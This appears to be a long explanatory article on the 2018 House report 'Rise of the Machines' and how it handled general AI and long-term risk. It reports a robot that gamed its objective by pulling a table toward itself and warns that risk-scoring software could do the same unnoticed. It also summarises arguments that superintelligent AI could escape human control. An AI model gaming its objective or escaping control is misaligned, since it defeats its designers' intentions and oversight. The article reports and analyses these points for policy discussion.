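Hurd and Kelly wanted a prize competition, or "Grand Challenge", that used data to solve a problem. Their model was DARPA's desert race for self-driving cars. No car got further than 7.5 miles in the first race, but five teams finished a 132-mile course eighteen months later. Hurd and Kelly did not name a problem for the new competition, though Clark had suggested several, including government waste and veterans' healthcare. Clark had also warned that contestants will pursue whatever goal the organisers set, even a bad one.

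DARPA ran a large AI contest in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software. It ended in August 2025 with a first prize of $4 million. DARPA had held a similar cybersecurity contest in 2016, so it had little need for the report to suggest another. The open data law also requires agencies to hold competitions or other events with their data, though they can meet this requirement by doing very little. In 2026 GAO accepted that AmeriCorps, the national service agency, had met it partly because the agency had put maps and charts of its data online.

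### Algorithms in government

Federal agencies now have to examine their own AI systems more closely but do not have to make them inspectable in Isbell's sense. In December 2020 Trump ordered most agencies to publish lists of the ways they use AI. OMB rules issued in April 2025 gave agencies a year to start testing "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect a person's benefits or liberty, assessing their effects and offering people a way to appeal. Officials can waive these rules, and outsiders have no general right to examine the data or the decisions. The rules do not bind states and counties, which run most of the courts that use risk scores.

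Other people had been pressing for such rules since at least ProPublica's investigation, and nothing on record traces them to Hurd and Kelly.

### The 2020 papers and the House resolution

The report's influence is much easier to trace in Hurd and Kelly's later work. Hurd lost his chairmanship when Democrats took the House in January 2019, and he and Kelly continued their work with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. In 2020 the center published four papers in consultation with them, on the workforce, national security, research and ethics. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2020) wrote in the national security paper that the effort was meant to further the work of "Rise of the Machines". Amazon, Palantir and seven other companies helped pay for the series, according to the center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers*.

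These papers recommended more than the report had. The third paper's main recommendation, according to Nextgov, was to double federal funding for AI research. The national security paper, written with CSET, called for strict export controls to keep sensitive technology from China, a subject the 2018 report did not discuss. When Representative Darrell Issa raised such controls in April 2018, Clark replied that they did not really apply to AI, because it ran on consumer hardware and used mathematics that anyone could learn. By 2020 Hurd and Kelly were also considering hardware, and their resolution that year named semiconductors and the machines that make them.

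The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1250* (2020) set out principles for a national AI strategy. It called for significantly more federal research money and for talks with China and Russia about shared concerns over AI safety. The House agreed to it by unanimous consent on 8 December 2020, as LegiScan's *US HR1250* (2020) shows. MeriTalk's *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House* counted 78 actions in it, none of them binding.

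The resolution cites "Rise of the Machines" by name. In *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Kelly (2020) told the House that it was "born out of those hearings". She also said she and Hurd had held the first congressional hearing on AI, although their own report lists two earlier Senate hearings.

Hurd hoped the resolution would give the next Congresses a framework for debating AI, according to *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020), from Rep. Robin Kelly's office. Within a month, Congress enacted a binding law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which created a White House office to coordinate AI research and told NIST to write its risk framework. But that law grew out of a bill that House Science Committee leaders had introduced in March 2020, six months before Hurd and Kelly were gathering co-sponsors for their resolution.

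## How the report treated general AI and long-term risk

Hurd and Kelly discuss general AI in a few sentences on the third page. They define it by its ability to move between tasks, call it "underdeveloped at this time", and explain that their examples all come from narrow AI. They do not return to the subject, and they do not discuss long-term risk, meaning harm from future systems much more capable than those of 2018, including loss of human control.

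The report's contents are closer to the title of an article that Hurd and Kelly cite on bias, "Forget Killer Robots – Bias is the Real AI Danger", than to its own title. *Rise of the Machines* is also the subtitle of the third Terminator film, released in 2003, in which a military AI starts a nuclear war. Hurd had opened the February hearing by saying that Hollywood's portrayal of AI was not accurate. In April he told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that he had asked people around the Capitol what AI was, and that those younger than him mentioned Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina*.

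### The shortened quotation

Hurd and Kelly support their claim that general AI was underdeveloped with only a remark by Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. At the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's February hearing, Representative Thomas Massie asked the witnesses what achievement in AI would deserve a big prize. Etzioni chose a system that could handle several tasks at once "without being retrained by hand every time", which he called "something that we're very far from being able to do today". He said researchers started almost from scratch with each new system, whether for medicine, driving or speech, and had to train it on millions of examples.

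Hurd and Kelly quote Etzioni as describing "more general systems . . . that can work across multiple tasks". Their ellipsis removes his words about such systems being very far away, and "underdeveloped" is milder, since it could mean that early versions already existed. They also end the quotation before Etzioni discusses retraining. That was the most useful part for a lay reader, because it gave them a sign to watch for, which was a system taking on a new task without engineers retraining it.

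Hurd and Kelly came close to discussing general AI again when they welcomed DARPA's programme for more adaptable systems. Adaptability is part of what separates general AI from narrow AI, but they presented the programme only as a boost to American leadership.

### Massie's question

The report credits the mathematician Alan Turing with a test of whether machines can think, but does not explain the test or mention that the subcommittee had discussed it. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the modern version in a footnote. A judge exchanges typed messages with either a person or a computer and then guesses which it was, and a computer passes if it can consistently fool judges.

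Massie and Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech had both worked in the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s. Both remembered Cog, a robot project there to build the equivalent of a three-year-old child. Isbell thought the real prize should go to whoever built something as sophisticated as a three- to five-year-old. Massie then asked all four witnesses how many years it would take for a machine to pass the Turing test.

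Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel answered "Twenty-plus". Isbell said he assumed it would happen the day after he died, "because that's how these things usually work". Etzioni treated the Turing test and human-level intelligence as separate questions, though Massie had combined them. He called the test "kind of a test of human gullibility" and feared that a machine would pass it much sooner than his colleagues had said. He thought true human-level intelligence was at least 20 or 25 years away, "effectively beyond the foreseeable future". Ian Buck of Nvidia compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but said "decades" when Massie pressed him for a number.

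Buck's comparison is a forecast, but it also implies that people can wait to plan for advanced AI, as they can for crowding on Mars, because they would have plenty of time to notice it coming. Whether that is true of AI depends on how quickly it arrives and how long it takes to learn to control it, and Massie's quick round of questions covered neither.

The witnesses were more specific about what was missing. Etzioni wanted public money for research on common sense, which companies would underfund, and on systems that learn from less data. Isbell wanted research on "long-lived" AI, which would have to learn and get along with people for decades instead of solving one problem and stopping. Hurd thought general AI would have to wait for quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines can. None of the February witnesses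 identified the lack of quantum computing as the obstacle, though Khosrowshahi included it in a list of hardware research that the government might support.

### What the April witnesses said about safety

Hurd raised general AI in April, when he asked Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI what the field's next technical milestone would be. She said that many researchers were looking towards systems that could do more general tasks. He asked whether that was nine months, a decade or 20 years away. She said it was "years and years away" and probably decades, but she was speaking for herself because the Partnership had no position and its members disagreed. The report leaves out both her forecast and her view that it was already useful to think about such systems.

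Ben Buchanan of Harvard spoke about safety to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology without being asked. He said the subject "conjures up notions of Terminator" but was often far more subtle in practice, "though the risk is still quite severe". He also said that researchers had "barely scratched the surface" of the work they could do on it, and that the United States should lead.

Buchanan's *Prepared Testimony* defines AI safety as research to ensure that systems in use stay aligned with their designers' original interests and do not pose unanticipated threats. He called the field vitally important and "too frequently neglected", and referred members to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. He did not call the risk severe in the written version, so a staff member working only from the prepared statements would have missed his strongest words.

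Jack Clark of OpenAI gave an example of such a failure. His laboratory had trained a robot to reach towards a water bottle on a table, and the researchers expected it to pick the bottle up. The robot instead learned to pull the table towards itself.

The robot's behaviour met the measure its designers had set. Programmers train such a system with an objective function, a formula that scores each outcome, and the system adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. If the score depends only on how close the hand is to the bottle, moving the table works as well as moving the arm. The designers wanted more than closeness, but they had not included the rest in the formula.

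Clark told this story in answer to a question about software that predicts crime or helps decide whom to release from jail. He warned that such a program might also be "pulling that table towards it", and that officials would have no easy way to find out. Both the robot and such software are narrow AI, so Hurd and Kelly's decision to limit their examples to narrow AI does not explain why they left out this kind of accident. Their passages on danger cover people who misuse AI and data that makes it biased, but not a system that works as built and pursues the wrong goal.

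Clark went further in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018). He told members that AI systems could make mistakes that seem "alien" to their developers, and suggested government competitions on AI safety and predictability. He also proposed giving one agency the main responsibility for measuring AI progress, and perhaps reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on technology until 1995. Regular measurement would have helped members notice if general AI was arriving sooner than the witnesses expected. Hurd and Kelly did support work on measuring safety, and they praised the AI Index, a Stanford project tracking the field, which Clark helped run.

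He also enclosed OpenAI's new charter, which defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's leaders wrote in the charter that they feared a race late in development "without time for adequate safety precautions". They promised to stop competing with another project and help it if it shared their concern for safety and came close to building such a system first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

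Hurd and Kelly mainly argued that the United States should stay ahead of China, and they did not consider that competition could itself make AI less safe. Staying ahead can be compatible with safety. Clark argued in the same statement that American leadership would let the country coordinate the world's response to AI, and a country that is comfortably ahead can slow down for safety without losing its lead. But this works only if the country is willing to use its lead this way, and the report gives no advice on when it should.

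*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018) focused more on systems already coming into use. One of the Partnership's first working groups dealt with AI in areas such as healthcare and transport, where errors can be fatal. Lyons wrote that tools that supplement or replace human decisions must be safe and respect the values and wishes of the people they affect.

### The 2016 White House position

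Hurd and Kelly cite the Obama administration's 2016 report and a GAO report for their definitions of narrow and general AI. Their rule that regulators should start with existing law also closely resembles the 2016 report's approach. But the 2016 report, by the National Science and Technology Council, defines general AI much more strictly than they do, as a future system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". A program that could translate a letter and then plan a journey might meet Hurd and Kelly's definition, but it would fall far short of the council's.

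In the covering letter, two senior White House officials wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years (before late 2036). The main text put general AI at least decades away and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts. A footnote gave a much wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries in the future. As a caution against optimism, it cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within 10 years, when it actually took 40.

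Unlike Hurd and Kelly, the Council discussed what might happen if general AI arrived. Some people expect that a sufficiently intelligent system could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until machines were far ahead of humans. If people could no longer understand or control such machines, the worst outcome would be human extinction. The Council noted that this runaway growth was far from certain, and that machine intelligence might instead keep improving gradually even after passing the human level.

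The Council concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified, and that working on today's problems of security, privacy and safety would build the ability to handle more extreme ones later. But it also called for research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed", and thought prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

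That was enough to please some of the people most worried about long-term AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies how to keep highly capable AI under control. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" and quoted the line about longer-term research.

Hurd and Kelly urged the Trump administration to build on the Obama reports and carry out their recommendations. In doing so, they indirectly endorsed the Council's work, including its interest in the long term. Their 15-page paper did not repeat the point, and few readers will have followed the footnote to find it.

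### Whether leaving it out was reasonable

There were good reasons to concentrate on narrow AI. Courts were already using risk scores, and hackers had stolen the personal data of millions of people. Every witness who gave a date for human-level or more general AI put it decades away. The House Subcommittee on Information Technology did not mention long-term risk in its stated purpose for the April hearing. Many members of Congress knew very little about AI, and a report that shared its title with a Terminator film and dwelt on superintelligence might have reinforced ideas they had picked up from films.

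The experts agreed less than they seemed to. Khosrowshahi was forecasting the Turing test, Etzioni human-level intelligence, and Lyons systems that could do more general tasks. A machine could achieve one of these long before another. The forecasts were also not fully independent, because Lyons had been executive secretary of the White House group that wrote the 2016 report. Her estimate of "decades" and the Council's therefore came partly from the same source. An expert range that began in 2030 also left some chance of general AI within 12 years of Hurd and Kelly's report.

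The subcommittee's remit is a weak excuse. Its jurisdiction included emerging technologies, and Hurd and Kelly wrote about autonomous weapons and the balance of power with China, neither of which has much to do with federal computer purchasing. They also asked every other committee to examine AI within its own field, and in the same paragraph they could have asked the science committees to look into safety research.

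A risk that is decades away is still worth researching now, even if it justifies less action than a nearer one. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system pursue the goal its designers intended, finding out may take decades too. When Hurd asked at the end of the April hearing what Congress should do next, Buchanan made a similar case. He saw it as an academic's job to think about topics that are "important but are not urgent", and encouraged congressional committees to do the same. He said some subjects in AI would never seem urgent in any given week but would still arrive very quickly.

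The Council's argument that the same policies make sense whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified is the best defence of the report, but only a partial one. The argument depended on also paying for long-term research, and Hurd and Kelly asked for more research money without saying that any of it should go to safety. It is least convincing on competition with China, the question they cared about most, because anyone who thinks superintelligence could escape human control has to ask how fast the race to build better AI should go, while people who think it is a fantasy have little reason to worry about racing.

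One paragraph would have been enough for Hurd and Kelly to report that the witnesses thought general AI was decades away, that one of them had nevertheless called the safety risk severe, and that little research existed. It would not have reduced their coverage of jobs or privacy.

### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts first proved wrong about the ability Etzioni had described. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic from a few typed examples, without retraining for each task. It did many of these things badly, but later models did them much better and could also interpret images. By 2026 people routinely used a single model to write software, translate documents and analyse data. By Hurd and Kelly's loose definition, general AI arrived within a few years of their report. It runs on ordinary computer chips,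 many of them Nvidia's, so it did not require quantum computing.

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test in which judges held two five-minute typed conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a program, and then chose which was the human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and less than half the time without that instruction.

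Khosrowshahi had estimated "Twenty-plus" years, but a model passed the test in seven, at least for short conversations. Etzioni was right that this would happen early, and about the reason. The model was the same with and without the persona, so the difference in results came from how well it played a part rather than from its intelligence.

The forecasts about human-level intelligence are harder to judge. The White House's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, and Etzioni's runs until at least 2038. By late 2026 the best models outperformed most people at many difficult intellectual tasks but were still unreliable at some that a competent employee handles well. People who disagree about whether this counts as general AI often disagree more about the definition than about what the models can do.

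### What the participants and Congress did next

Several people at the April hearing later worked on advanced AI. In 2021 Hurd joined the board of OpenAI, whose charter Clark had given him three years earlier. He left in 2023, when he ran for president. Kelly stayed in Congress. The resolution that she and Hurd took through the House in 2020 went beyond their report by calling for talks with China and Russia on AI safety.

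Clark left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, with Amodei and others. In June 2025 he told a House committee on competition with China that he expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months. He has a commercial interest in people believing this, but he was concerned about safety well before the company existed.

In 2018 Buchanan gave the subcommittee no date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He later became President Biden's special adviser on AI. In March 2025, after leaving the White House, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that he expected systems fitting the term "artificial general intelligence" within a couple of years, although he disliked the term.

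Congress was slow to take up the subject. In late 2023, senators held a series of closed meetings with AI experts, including one on long-term risk and keeping AI aligned with human intentions. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force published a much longer successor to Hurd and Kelly's report. It arranged its chapters by policy area, from data privacy to agriculture, as the 2018 report had largely done, and had no chapter on general AI.

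By September 2026, some members of Congress wanted to go much further and had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Any such ban has to specify which systems are too capable to build. Hurd and Kelly's definition of general AI would not work for this because it covers chatbots that millions of people already use.
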